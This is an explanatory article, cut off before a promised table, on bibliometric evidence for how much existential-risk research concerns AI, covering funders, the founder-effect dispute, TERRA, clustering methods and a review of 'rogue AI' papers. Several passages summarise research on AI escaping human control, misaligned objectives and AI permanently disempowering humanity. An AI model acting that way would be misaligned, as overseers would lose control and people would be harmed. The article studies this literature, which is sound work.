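# How much of existential-risk research is about AI? Evidence from publications and citations

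## Why count papers on existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" means the risk of an event that kills a large part of humanity or seriously harms well-being worldwide. Researchers who use these terms study hazards including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). Over about two decades their work has grown from a few philosophical papers into a small academic field with its own institutes and donors.

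*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI gets more papers in the field than any other single hazard, with climate change a close second. Some people think AI leads because the danger is large, while others think it leads because the field's founders and funders happened to care about AI.

Publications include dates, authors, addresses, reference lists and sometimes the name of a funder. Researchers can use bibliometrics, the quantitative study of such records, to check the historical claims that each side of this argument relies on, but not to measure how dangerous AI is.

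### The two terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss. Genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would end intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition includes catastrophes that people survive but can never recover from, but not a conventional world war, because humanity could recover from it.

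The term "global catastrophic risk" came into use with a 2008 essay collection of that name, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Their definition covers any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and Jehn and colleagues call it perhaps the vaguest available. A companion web page, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives rough bounds but no exact threshold. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not qualify, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion does. Cremer and Kemp (2021) note in *Democratising Risk* that later definitions tend to require a large loss of life, such as a tenth of humanity.

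Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but the reverse is not true. The catastrophic-risk literature consists of publications that use either term in these senses. It is far smaller than the literature on the hazards themselves. For example, a climate scientist can spend a career studying extreme warming without using either term.

### The institutes and their donors

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It is known largely for supporting charities for the global poor, but its donors also fund much of the work on existential risk. The main donor is Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

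Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria to housing. It also said it began working on AI safety, meaning research on preventing harm from AI systems, in 2015. Acknowledgements in papers from before the change use the name Open Philanthropy.

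Four research institutes come up again and again:

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, studied large questions about humanity's future and did much to establish the idea of existential risk.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn co-founded, works on several hazards.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that also works across hazards.
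- The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people after a catastrophe that ruins harvests worldwide, such as a nuclear winter.

FHI had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page, so it qualifies as an EA-funded institution. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. If FHI's output fell after 2020, the freeze is a more obvious cause than any loss of interest in AI.

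### The dispute

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working in the field when they wrote their critique, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at CSER. They argue that the study of existential risk was founded on a "techno-utopian approach" that still dominates it. This approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in humans becoming something more than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize total well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. Advanced AI is central to the future this approach envisions, so people who hold these beliefs have a reason to think about AI before they look at any data on hazards.

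Cremer and Kemp also used Open Philanthropy's grants database to calculate that, as of December 2021, grants totaled $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. They concede that not all the AI grants concerned existential risk. They also say that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

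Their other complaint is about evidence. Extensive data on climate change limits what anyone can claim about it. Nobody has such data on superhuman AI, so nobody can rule out a scenario in which it kills everyone, and that scenario stays at the top of the list. They argue that a ranking made this way will partly express "researchers' personal preferences, biases, and imagination". This could be true even if the founders and donors had no influence, and counting papers does little to test it. Publication data is more useful for testing the claims about people and money.

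Mollie Gleiberman (2023) makes a stronger version of the founder argument in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*. Gleiberman analysed 4,836 documents from EA forums, organisations and leaders, and concluded that AI safety and existential risk had been at the core of the movement from its inception, behind a public image of poverty relief. This is good evidence about the movement but weaker evidence about the academic literature, since people can discuss an agenda on forums for years without publishing on it in journals.

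Jehn and colleagues are milder, saying only that the focus on AI is "likely related to the history of the field". Kemp co-wrote both their review and the critique, and five of the review's nine authors list ALLFED or CSER as an affiliation. The main count therefore comes from people with a stake in how the field divides its attention, although they have published their code and data for others to check.

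The opposing view is that AI leads because people examined the hazards and found the case for worrying about AI convincing, and progress in AI then strengthened that case. The best-documented example is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes his move from sceptic to advocate. He first heard the argument about AI in 2007 and guessed that the relevant experts had good reasons to ignore it. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group then pressing the argument hardest.

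The full write-up, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains what changed Karnofsky's view. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in machine learning, and came to suspect that their colleagues had no strong counterarguments and were just uninterested. Bostrom then published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unpersuasive. Advances in deep learning also weakened his earlier belief that future AI would work as a passive, transparent tool.

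In Karnofsky's account, the argument came first and the money followed. But he also says that his growing respect for the EA community made him more willing to trust its arguments, and that the attention AI risk had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to people in that community. One person's account of his own reasons may be too little evidence for either explanation, so the publication record is the obvious place to look next.

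### What each explanation predicts

In biology, a "founder effect" occurs when a population descended from a few individuals keeps their peculiarities. In the EA Forum thread *Is founder effects EA jargon*, one commenter applies the term to people interested in existential risk, saying the group keeps some of the oddities of its unusual first members. If this explains AI's lead, AI's share of papers should be high from the first years, a small set of authors should have written most of the AI papers, and the same few donors should have funded them.

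If the rival explanation is right, AI's share of the papers should start lower and rise as evidence comes in. A growing proportion of authors should also come from computer science or law departments with no earlier ties to the institutes or their donors.

The founder effect is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's early paper, which ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. If this paper had set the agenda, nanotechnology should be a major topic in the literature, but it is not among the ten main topics that Jehn and colleagues found. They do report that much of the early work after Bostrom's paper gave major attention to AI. A founder effect would therefore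 have to come from later choices by founders and donors, who may have been responding to evidence.

Several other patterns fit both explanations. A computer scientist who starts writing about AI risk on an EA grant looks like a newcomer if we classify researchers by affiliation, but an insider if we classify them by funding. Heavy EA funding also fits both explanations. Karnofsky used neglect by others as one of three criteria when he argued for making AI a priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A donor who looks for neglected subjects will pay for a large part of any field it enters early, whether or not the subject deserves the money.

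A count based on terms such as "existential risk" could also favour AI from the outset, regardless of the field's founders or the strength of the evidence. Scholars of nuclear war, unlike people worried about AI catastrophe, had their own research community decades before anyone coined "existential risk", so they had little need of the new vocabulary. Jehn and colleagues suggest that hazards discussed mainly in the last two decades are more likely to be tied to the newer terms.

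### Why 2014 and 2023

*Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and brought the argument about AI to a much wider audience. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, released an open letter, and received $10 million from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety the same year. This makes 2014 a sensible place to divide the record, but comparing the papers before and after it is a poor way to test between the two explanations. A founder of the field wrote the book, an outside expert endorsed its central worry, and new funding followed within months, so any later rise in AI papers could come from all three.

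The second date marks OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within months, millions of people had used a capable language model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

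If evidence drives attention, the number of new authors should start to rise sharply in 2023. Even here the separation is imperfect, because Open Philanthropy supported the Future of Life Institute's research grants in 2015. Journals are also slow, so some of the papers these events prompted will be dated 2024 or later.

### What the records can show

Publication counts show how much researchers write about a subject and when. A passing mention counts as much as a book-length study unless someone reads the documents and sorts them. AI's share of a collection, the number of AI papers divided by the total, also depends on what else the collection includes.

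Citations show which works later authors draw on. Cremer and Kemp found that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different way of analysing the risks had 24. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013 and had far longer to collect citations. A citation may also come from a critic.

Affiliations show where authors work, and so whether a subject has spread beyond the institutes where it began. They are often too coarse for this dispute. OpenAlex, the open research catalogue that Jehn and colleagues used, mainly records universities, so a paper from FHI looks like any other paper from Oxford.

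Funding acknowledgments can link a paper to a specific donor, which is the evidence most needed for the founder argument. But authors have to report the funding themselves, and an author whose salary comes from a general grant to an institute may not think to name the donor. Grant totals do not solve this problem, because the $196 million that Cremer and Kemp counted for AI may have paid for research papers but also for staff, training or policy work that never produced a paper.

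## How do researchers decide which papers belong to the field?

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), tried to show how little scholars studied human extinction by comparing it with less important subjects. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications, for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". He found fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles. His bar chart of the results has a scale that stops at 1,000 papers and no printed values, so it doesn't give exact counts.

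The count shows that few scholars used the phrase "human extinction", but it is a poor measure of how much research bears on the danger. Bostrom concedes in a note that much literature deals with individual existential risks. It is much easier to write about those risks without that phrase than to write about dung beetles without the term "dung beetle".

An EA Forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), repeats the exercise in Google Scholar for work published since 2018. The searches returned 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and adding terms for asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Turning off Google Scholar's "include citations" setting then cut the dung beetle results to 1,080 and hardly changed the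 other total, which was now the larger of the two. But in a sample of the results, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others were unrelated to human survival.

A phrase search misses relevant papers and catches irrelevant ones, and small changes to the search can reverse the finding. Two later projects tried to improve on this method. One searched very broadly and asked volunteers to sort the papers it found. The other searched for just two phrases and sorted the papers mainly by their reference lists.

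### Sorting by vote

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is an online bibliography run from CSER, the Cambridge centre. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues describe its first ten months in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020). They took their first search terms from an existing bibliography of global risks, then added terms to catch the entries that a Scopus search had missed. The final 29 phrases include "existential risk" but also "doom", "apocalypse" and "end of the world".

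A search like that returns many irrelevant papers, so the criteria for keeping a paper matter a great deal. TERRA treats a risk as catastrophic if it would cause at least about 10 million deaths, and as existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is low compared with some other definitions, which require the deaths of a tenth of humanity, now about 800 million people. A paper does not have to use either term, but it must explicitly discuss the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk. For example, a paper on the chance that an asteroid could kill everyone qualifies, but a paper on the geological traces of a past impact does not. TERRA also excludes work about art, fiction or religion, even if it discusses an apocalypse.

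The volunteers also tagged papers by hazard. CSER's published scheme puts superintelligence under AI and nuclear weapons under "war or terrorism", while a paper on lethal autonomous weapons could carry both tags. Shares calculated from these tags can therefore add up to more than 100%.

Anyone could take part, and by 31 August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 publications in the database, mostly from titles and abstracts. At least one person had marked 2,313 of the assessed publications, or 23%, as relevant. Nineteen people had qualified for an offer of co-authorship by assessing at least 500 publications each, and eight of them came from CSER.

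The volunteers used the same written criteria but often disagreed about which papers were relevant. Two or more people assessed 5,961 of the publications. Of these, 1,722 got at least one vote for relevance but only 628 got two or more, so requiring two votes would shrink the literature by nearly two-thirds. On average, for each person who called a paper relevant, about one other person called it irrelevant. The volunteers agreed much more easily on which papers to exclude.

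The volunteers also agreed more about some hazards than others. Agreement was significantly above average for papers on AI, biotechnology, climate change, natural pandemics and cosmic disasters such as asteroid impacts. It was close to average for war or terrorism, ecosystem failure and geological disasters. A stricter voting rule would therefore probably raise AI's share and lower nuclear war's, even if no new papers were published on either. Shackelford and colleagues warn against marginalizing the hazards with less agreement. They also say the pattern might arise because the more distinctive risks are bigger, or because their volunteers were not a random sample of researchers.

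### What the neural network adds

New papers keep arriving, so Shackelford and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to estimate the probability that a paper is relevant. They gave it the first 200 words of each abstract and people's judgments of whether the paper was relevant. They trained it on 80% of the assessed papers that had abstracts and tested it on the other 20%.

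Precision and recall measure how well the network identifies relevant papers. Precision is the percentage of papers the network predicts to be relevant that human assessors also judged relevant. Recall is the percentage of all papers the assessors judged relevant that the network finds. The assessors often disagreed with each other.

A lower probability threshold finds more of the relevant papers but also lets in more irrelevant ones. The team offered three settings, and tried them on 2,758 publications that nobody had yet assessed:

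| Setting | Predicted relevant | Precision | Probably relevant | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High recall | 1,258 | 24% | 305 | 96% |
| Medium recall | 696 | 33% | 233 | 75% |
| Low recall | 243 | 50% | 122 | 50% |

The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third, before rounding. For the high-recall setting, 1,258 × 0.2422 is about 305. A reviewer using this setting would read 1,258 abstracts instead of 2,758, reject about three in four, and miss roughly 4% of the relevant papers. These are estimates, because the team measured precision and recall on the test papers and the network may do better or worse on new ones. A later table in CSER's *Machine Learning* lists 1,133 predictions at the high-recall setting, of which about 238 were likely to be relevant, so precision was slightly lower at 21%.

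Each month the network screens new search results, and the project emails the likely ones to participants. TERRA adds a paper to its bibliography only after at least one person has assessed it. The network's precision is so low that counting its predictions as papers in the field would overstate the field's size about fourfold.

Shackelford and colleagues mention the dung-beetle comparison and reply that the literature on existential risk is voluminous and growing exponentially. They searched for 29 phrases and Bostrom searched for one, so the two findings are compatible. Their data also give a reason to distrust growth figures from raw searches, because the number of matching publications rose over the decades but the proportion that anyone judged relevant fell.

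TERRA also has gaps. Scopus mainly covers journal articles, so the bibliography lacks many of the books that shaped the field. A fifth of the search results had not yet been assessed when the team wrote its paper.

A paper's acknowledgements can leave out some of its funders. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* acknowledges the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the David and Claudia Harding Foundation, but Cambridge's repository record for the article instead lists the Casey & Family Foundation and Matthew Wage as sponsors.

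### Sorting by references

Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex on 3 July 2024 for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search covered titles and abstracts, and the full text where OpenAlex had it. It returned 3,437 documents.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a good search term because hardly anyone outside the field uses it. "Existential risk" is much worse because people also use it for the danger an illness poses to one patient, or for a threat to an industry. The search also covered full texts, so a single passing mention could be enough to include a paper.

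The team used bibliographic coupling to separate existential-risk research from unrelated papers. This method treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. Papers on AI catastrophe tend to share references with one another, but few with a paper on how patients cope with cancer. Researchers can use the method without reading the papers, as long as the reference lists are accurate.

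Some shared references are more informative than others. If half the field cites Bostrom's 2002 paper, two documents that both cite it may have little else in common. If only two documents in the whole collection cite some obscure report, they are probably about the same thing. The team therefore used fractional counting, which divides the contribution of each shared reference by the number of times the collection cites it:

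link between two documents = sum of 1/n over their shared references

Here n is the number of times the collection cites a reference. Suppose two papers share three references, which the collection cites 2, 5 and 10 times. The link between the two papers is 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.8. Simply counting the shared references would give 3 and treat them as equally informative.

A document's total link strength is the sum of its links to every other document in the collection. Jehn and colleagues discarded documents with a total below 2, explaining that these share only a single reference with all the others.

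That explanation does not quite fit the formula. If n documents cite a reference, that reference links each document to n − 1 others with a strength of 1/n per link, so it adds (n − 1)/n to each document's total. The three references in the example would add 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.2, enough to keep the document. But each reference adds less than 1, so a document with only two shared references could never reach 2, and the cut-off would remove more documents than the team says.

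The explanation works if the divisor is n − 1 instead of n. Each shared reference then adds 1 to the total, and only documents with fewer than two shared references fall below the cutoff. The software probably used n − 1, since the team also says that a document's total can be as large as its number of references. The link in the example would then be 1 + 1/4 + 1/9, or about 1.36. The choice of divisor affects whether a document is included only if it has two or three shared references, but someone reproducing the review would need to know which divisor to use.

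The cut-off could also affect the argument about founders. A law professor might write a paper about extinction from AI that cites Bostrom once and otherwise cites only cases and statutes that no other paper in the collection uses. That paper would drop out because it has only one shared reference, while papers by researchers at the specialist institutes, who cite one another's work, would stay in. The method may therefore make the field look more close-knit than it is, although newcomers who share references with other newcomers would stay in.

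### From 3,437 documents to 1,105

Roughly half the documents had no connection to the main group. Many of these shared few references with the others, but in some cases OpenAlex had a faulty reference list or none at all. Jehn and colleagues searched the discarded documents by hand and found relevant work, including many books, Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field, and Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 analysis of existential risk from AI. The review discusses these works separately, outside its ten clusters.

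The team grouped the connected documents using the default clustering settings in VOSviewer, a program for mapping networks of publications. The program assigns each document to exactly one cluster, grouping documents that are more strongly linked to one another than chance would predict. The team dropped clusters of five or fewer documents.

The remaining steps relied on human judgement. Each author read titles and abstracts from the clusters and independently wrote a short description of every cluster, and the group then agreed on names. They excluded eight clusters that a majority of them thought had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. They then divided up the rest for closer reading and removed three more small clusters with very few relevant documents. That left ten clusters containing 1,105 documents, about a third of the documents the search had found.

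Because the authors voted on whole clusters, some irrelevant papers remain. The review acknowledges a number of false positives in its transhumanism cluster and says most papers in its pandemics cluster use "existential risk" only as a general description of danger. The vote could also have removed relevant papers that were in off-topic clusters.

A cluster's name is also only a rough guide to the subject of each paper in it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks of every kind, is in the cluster on global resilience and food security. Some papers on the dangers of AI are in a cluster called "Reasoning and risk", while the AI cluster includes papers on whether machines could deserve moral consideration. The number of papers in the AI cluster could therefore be higher or lower than the number about AI risk.

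Excluding a cluster also changes AI's share of the collection, even if the cluster contains no AI papers. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, 250 of them about AI. Keeping one more cluster of 100 documents, none about AI, would lower the share from 25% to about 23%. A single vote to exclude a cluster therefore makes little difference, but the team excluded eleven.

### How far to trust the judgements

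The journal published both anonymous referees' reports on Jehn and colleagues' review. The first referee wrote that interpreting articles and developing the clusters involved much "subjective" evaluation and that "reproductions are unlikely to produce the exact same results", but still called the methods solid and as explicit as they could be. The second referee also found the methods valid and clear, but would have liked more on which writings were most influential and less emphasis on who had published most. The published review discusses both topics.

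The referees' confidence seems reasonable for the broad outline. Other researchers might well have named the clusters differently or kept another one, but they would have started from the same search results and links. The subjective steps matter more for small differences between hazards, such as which of two similarly sized clusters ranks higher.

All nine authors had previous experience or publications in the field, which helps in recognizing relevant papers but also means that insiders decided which papers belonged. The authors declared no competing interests, which somewhat understates the possible conflicts from Open Philanthropy's funding of the research and from several authors' employers.

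The direction of any bias is unclear. In a comment beneath the EA Forum summary of Jehn and colleagues, someone who appears to be Jehn urges Open Philanthropy and another funder to put more money into work on catastrophic risks other than AI, and says that ALLFED, Jehn's employer, was having to cut a large part of its programmes. Someone in that position has a reason to emphasize AI's dominance, while someone grateful to the donor might play it down. TERRA is not a fully independent check, because Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram worked on both projects.

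Readers can check the count themselves, because Jehn and colleagues released their code and data on Zenodo, a public archive, and printed the exact OpenAlex query in the article. The saved data are a better starting point for checking the original numbers than a new search, which would return a different total because OpenAlex keeps adding and correcting records. With the documents and their reference lists, a reader can recalculate the links, try both divisors, and see how many papers the cut-off removes. Readers can also use the code for the charts to check the number of documents in each cluster and year.

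The votes are harder to check, because a script cannot repeat a judgement about whether a cluster is on topic. But the article identifies the excluded clusters by number and states the majority rule, so a reader can read the titles, restore any doubtful cluster, and recalculate AI's share.

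## Which hazards receive the most attention?

AI receives the most attention, with climate change a close second. Jehn and colleagues estimate that around a quarter of the publications in a typical year focus on AI. The collection grew by just over 150 documents in 2023, and a quarter of that is only about 40 papers.

The quarter appears to be the AI cluster's share because, according to the same sentence, "essentially all the other clusters also discuss AI at least in part". It therefore leaves out some papers about AI. It also includes some papers that have little to do with human extinction.

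### The ten clusters

Only some of the ten clusters are about a particular hazard. Jehn and colleagues don't sort them by type, but their descriptions suggest roughly this division:

| Cluster | Type | What the papers cover |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | One hazard | Dangers of AI, replies to those arguments, present-day harms, the moral status of machines |
| Climate change | One hazard | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, risks of solar geoengineering |
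| Pandemics | One hazard | How governments and the public handle pandemics, often COVID-19 |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | One hazard, loosely | Synthetic biology and its possible uses and misuses |
| Global resilience and food security | Several hazards | Feeding people after volcanic eruptions, nuclear war or the loss of electricity |
| Foundations | General | Definitions, classifications, methods, duties to future generations |
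| Governance | General | International law and institutions, with many papers on solar geoengineering |
| Risk management and mitigation | General | Interacting disasters, supply chains, regulation of new technology |
| Reasoning and risk | General | Biases in how people judge risk, often with AI as the example |
| Transhumanism | General | Altering human beings, especially to make them more moral |

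Half the clusters cover general questions, such as how to define a catastrophe or whether people can think sensibly about one. A paper outside the AI cluster is therefore often not about another hazard.

Jehn and colleagues plot the size of each cluster in their supplement, but their text gives only the order of the two largest and a rough figure of a quarter. If AI had 25% of the 1,105 documents (about 276) and climate change had 22%, the other eight clusters would share 53%, an average of between 6% and 7% each. AI and climate change would then be close in size and far ahead of the rest.

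### AI papers outside the AI cluster

Because the clusters are based on reference lists, some papers about AI are in other clusters. The transhumanism cluster includes Lavazza and Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), which proposes building intelligent machines as humanity's "heirs" that could carry on what is best in the species if people die out. Boyd and Wilson's 2020 paper on threats from AI is in "Reasoning and risk", where most papers on a specific danger are about AI or another technology.

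AI is more of a side issue in other clusters. Carayannis and Draper (2023), in the governance cluster, propose a global peace treaty, partly to reduce the risk that a state uses a superintelligent AI in war. Leslie and colleagues (2021), in the pandemics cluster, examine how biased AI systems could worsen inequalities in health care during COVID-19, a topic that has little to do with AI as an existential risk.

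"Essentially all" may be a slight overstatement, because Jehn and colleagues mention no AI papers in their description of the climate cluster. They also don't say how many papers in the other clusters are mainly about AI and how many only mention it. AI's share of the whole collection would stay near 25% if nearly all the papers outside the AI cluster only mentioned it, but would rise to between 32% and 33% if one in ten were mainly about it.

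### What the AI cluster contains

Most papers in the AI cluster examine the dangers of AI, and most of those concern existential risk. Some are surveys, such as Turchin and Denkenberger (2020), which classifies possible catastrophes by how advanced the AI is, from narrow systems that cannot improve themselves to mature ones that have been improving themselves for a long time. Others address a single problem. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Sotala and Gloor (2017) write about futures in which most people survive but suffer terribly.

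The cluster also includes papers by people who think the danger is exaggerated. Müller and Cannon (2022) and Asp (2019) criticise the arguments for existential risk from AI, and Jehn and colleagues place both among the papers arguing that attention should go instead to dangers such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons. Obschonka and Audretsch (2020) stress what AI can do for people, such as help them analyse data. A bibliometric count correctly treats all of these papers as attention to AI, but they aren't evidence that their authors fear it.

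Another group of papers is about harms from AI systems with narrow tasks. These harms can be serious without threatening civilization. Page and colleagues (2018) discuss malfunctions, malicious attacks and systems whose objectives do not match what people want. Bullock (2019) looks at problems when governments use AI to make bureaucratic decisions.

The papers on digital minds have even less to do with extinction. Harris and Anthis (2021), who were concerned with possible harm to machines, reviewed the literature on the ethics of artificial entities and concluded that most scholars think such entities could, in principle, deserve moral consideration. Bryson and colleagues (2017) argued against making them legal persons, on the grounds that nobody could hold a machine accountable as they would a human.

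Jehn and colleagues write that "the majority" of papers in the cluster are about existential risk and that a substantial subset are not, but they give no numbers. Since the cluster is a quarter of the literature, its papers on existential risk from AI, including the sceptical ones, make up between an eighth and a quarter of the literature.

This discount should apply to climate research as well as AI research. Only two documents in the climate cluster examine what would count as an existential risk from climate change. Huggel and colleagues (2022) include threats to the survival and basic needs of a single person or community as well as those to humanity. Xu and Ramanathan (2017) define risk levels by temperature, calling warming above 3°C catastrophic and above 5°C beyond catastrophic. Many of the other climate papers concern displacement, conflict or the side effects of geoengineering.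 By contrast, in most of the AI papers that use the term "existential risk", it refers to extinction. Counting only papers about extinction would lower the figures for both hazards and could well widen AI's lead.

### How papers on out-of-control AI describe the danger

In a newer review, *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) look more closely at papers that are mainly about existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024, they searched Scopus and a similar database, Web of Science, for "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction" together with AI, and for phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 records, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the full articles. At least two of the three authors read each of these 81 papers.

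Of the distinct records, 43% met the inclusion criteria, which required papers to be in English and to focus mainly on existential risk and AI's role in it, rather than mention existential risk only briefly. That percentage can't be applied directly to Jehn and colleagues' AI cluster, because their cut-off had already removed some loosely connected documents. But Jehn and colleagues did not then screen papers individually, so the 43% figure is still a reason to expect a fair number of loosely related papers in their cluster.

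Bareis and colleagues asked how the 81 papers define AI, when they expect it to escape human control, and what they think this would require. Many of the definitions compare machines with people. Some papers use the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, or victories in games such as chess and Go. Others list abilities. Dung, for example, suggests that a dangerous system would have to beat humans in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and be reasonably competent in many more.

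Many of the papers tie the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or some other mental state. Bareis and colleagues object that these papers tend to assume machines will acquire such states instead of showing how they could. The objection is fair to those papers, but it does not apply to definitions like Dung's, because a program can be good at hacking without being aware of anything.

The papers on timing are full of numbers that don't agree:

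- Several cite a survey of experts in which the average forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061.
- Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest.
- Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that building AI agents out of language models could bring the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI down to about 0.05%.

Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look more precise than they are. They also found that almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. Thorstad and Leggett are exceptions. Thorstad argues that rapid self-improvement would run into resource shortages and physical limits, and that people who believe in it need much stronger evidence. Leggett compares an uncontrollable AI to a corporate market system that already manipulates people.

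The papers in the sample were chosen because they are mainly about existential risk from AI, but several argue against the standard account of that risk. Hyde calls the idea of moral duties to people a million years from now "utter folly". Johnson and Verdicchio complain that futurists present misleading and sometimes contradictory scenarios.

Bareis and colleagues are also critics, and want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how companies and governments use AI now. They tend to write "a considerable proportion" or "a small number" where they could have given a figure from their 81 papers, so their review is better evidence of which framings exist than of how common each one is. It covers only peer-reviewed work published through September 2024. Because every paper in it concerns AI, it can't be used to estimate AI's share of the wider field.

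This sample also includes Lavazza and Vilaça's paper about humanity's heirs. One team counted it as a paper on existential risk from AI, while the other team's software classified it under transhumanism.

### Hazards on a list and hazards in a title

Counting papers is only one way to see what a field cares about. Rumtin Sepasspour, who had worked on policy in the Australian prime minister's department, took another approach in GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023). His complaint is that policy usually deals with one catastrophe at a time, although many of them call for similar preparations. As Jehn and colleagues report, he reviewed the literature and found that it most commonly includes eight hazards:

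- AI
- biotechnology
- climate change
- ecological collapse
- asteroids and other near-Earth objects
- nuclear weapons
- pandemics
- supervolcanic eruptions

AI and supervolcanoes are each one of the eight hazards listed here, but a paper can mention all eight in its introduction and then focus on one. In Jehn and colleagues' data, only AI, biotechnology, climate change and pandemics have something like a cluster of their own. Supervolcanoes come up mostly in research on food security. Nuclear war has no cluster, and appears in the food security research mainly as a reason to study something else.

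Asteroids and ecological collapse are almost absent from existential-risk research. Jehn and colleagues suggest that asteroids receive little attention because a large impact is very unlikely any time soon and its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. They find the lack of research on ecological collapse more surprising, given how likely and damaging it could be. They guess that ecologists, like scholars of nuclear war, already had their own research community.

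Authors who list AI as a hazard also differ in which danger they mean. Avin and colleagues (2018), for example, include "weaponized artificial intelligence", which is a danger from people using AI as a weapon rather than from a system escaping their control.

Volunteers for TERRA, the crowdsourced bibliography, could give one paper several hazard tags. Shackelford and colleagues chart the number of papers under each of ten tags but don't state the figures in the text. Those figures would not be directly comparable with the quarter found by clustering. If 25 papers out of 100 were mainly about AI and another 20 compared AI with other hazards, the references in those 20 might place them in other clusters. AI would then have 25% of the papers by cluster but 45% by tag. The project's concept map, a visual guide to the bibliography, uses a snapshot of articles from March 2020, according to CSER's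 *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, so it leaves out most of the research on COVID-19 and everything written since ChatGPT.

### How far AI dominates

In Jehn and colleagues' data, AI is the main focus of about one paper in four. That is more than any other single hazard but well short of a majority, although they write of the "dominance" of AI in the field.

Even when the general clusters are left out, AI almost certainly accounts for less than half of the remaining papers. Excluding those clusters does raise its share. If they held 40% of the documents, for example, AI would have 25 of the remaining 60, or about 42%. Climate change is a close second, so AI has only a little over half of the papers in those two clusters combined, and adding pandemics, biotechnology and food security lowers its share further.

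## How does AI's share change when the literature is defined differently?

AI's share of about a quarter applies only to documents that contain "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The wider literature on these risks includes a lot of research on nuclear war, which would lower AI's share, and a lot of informal writing about AI, which would raise it.

### A worked example

Suppose 276 of the 1,105 documents in the collection are about AI. The additions in this table are also hypothetical:

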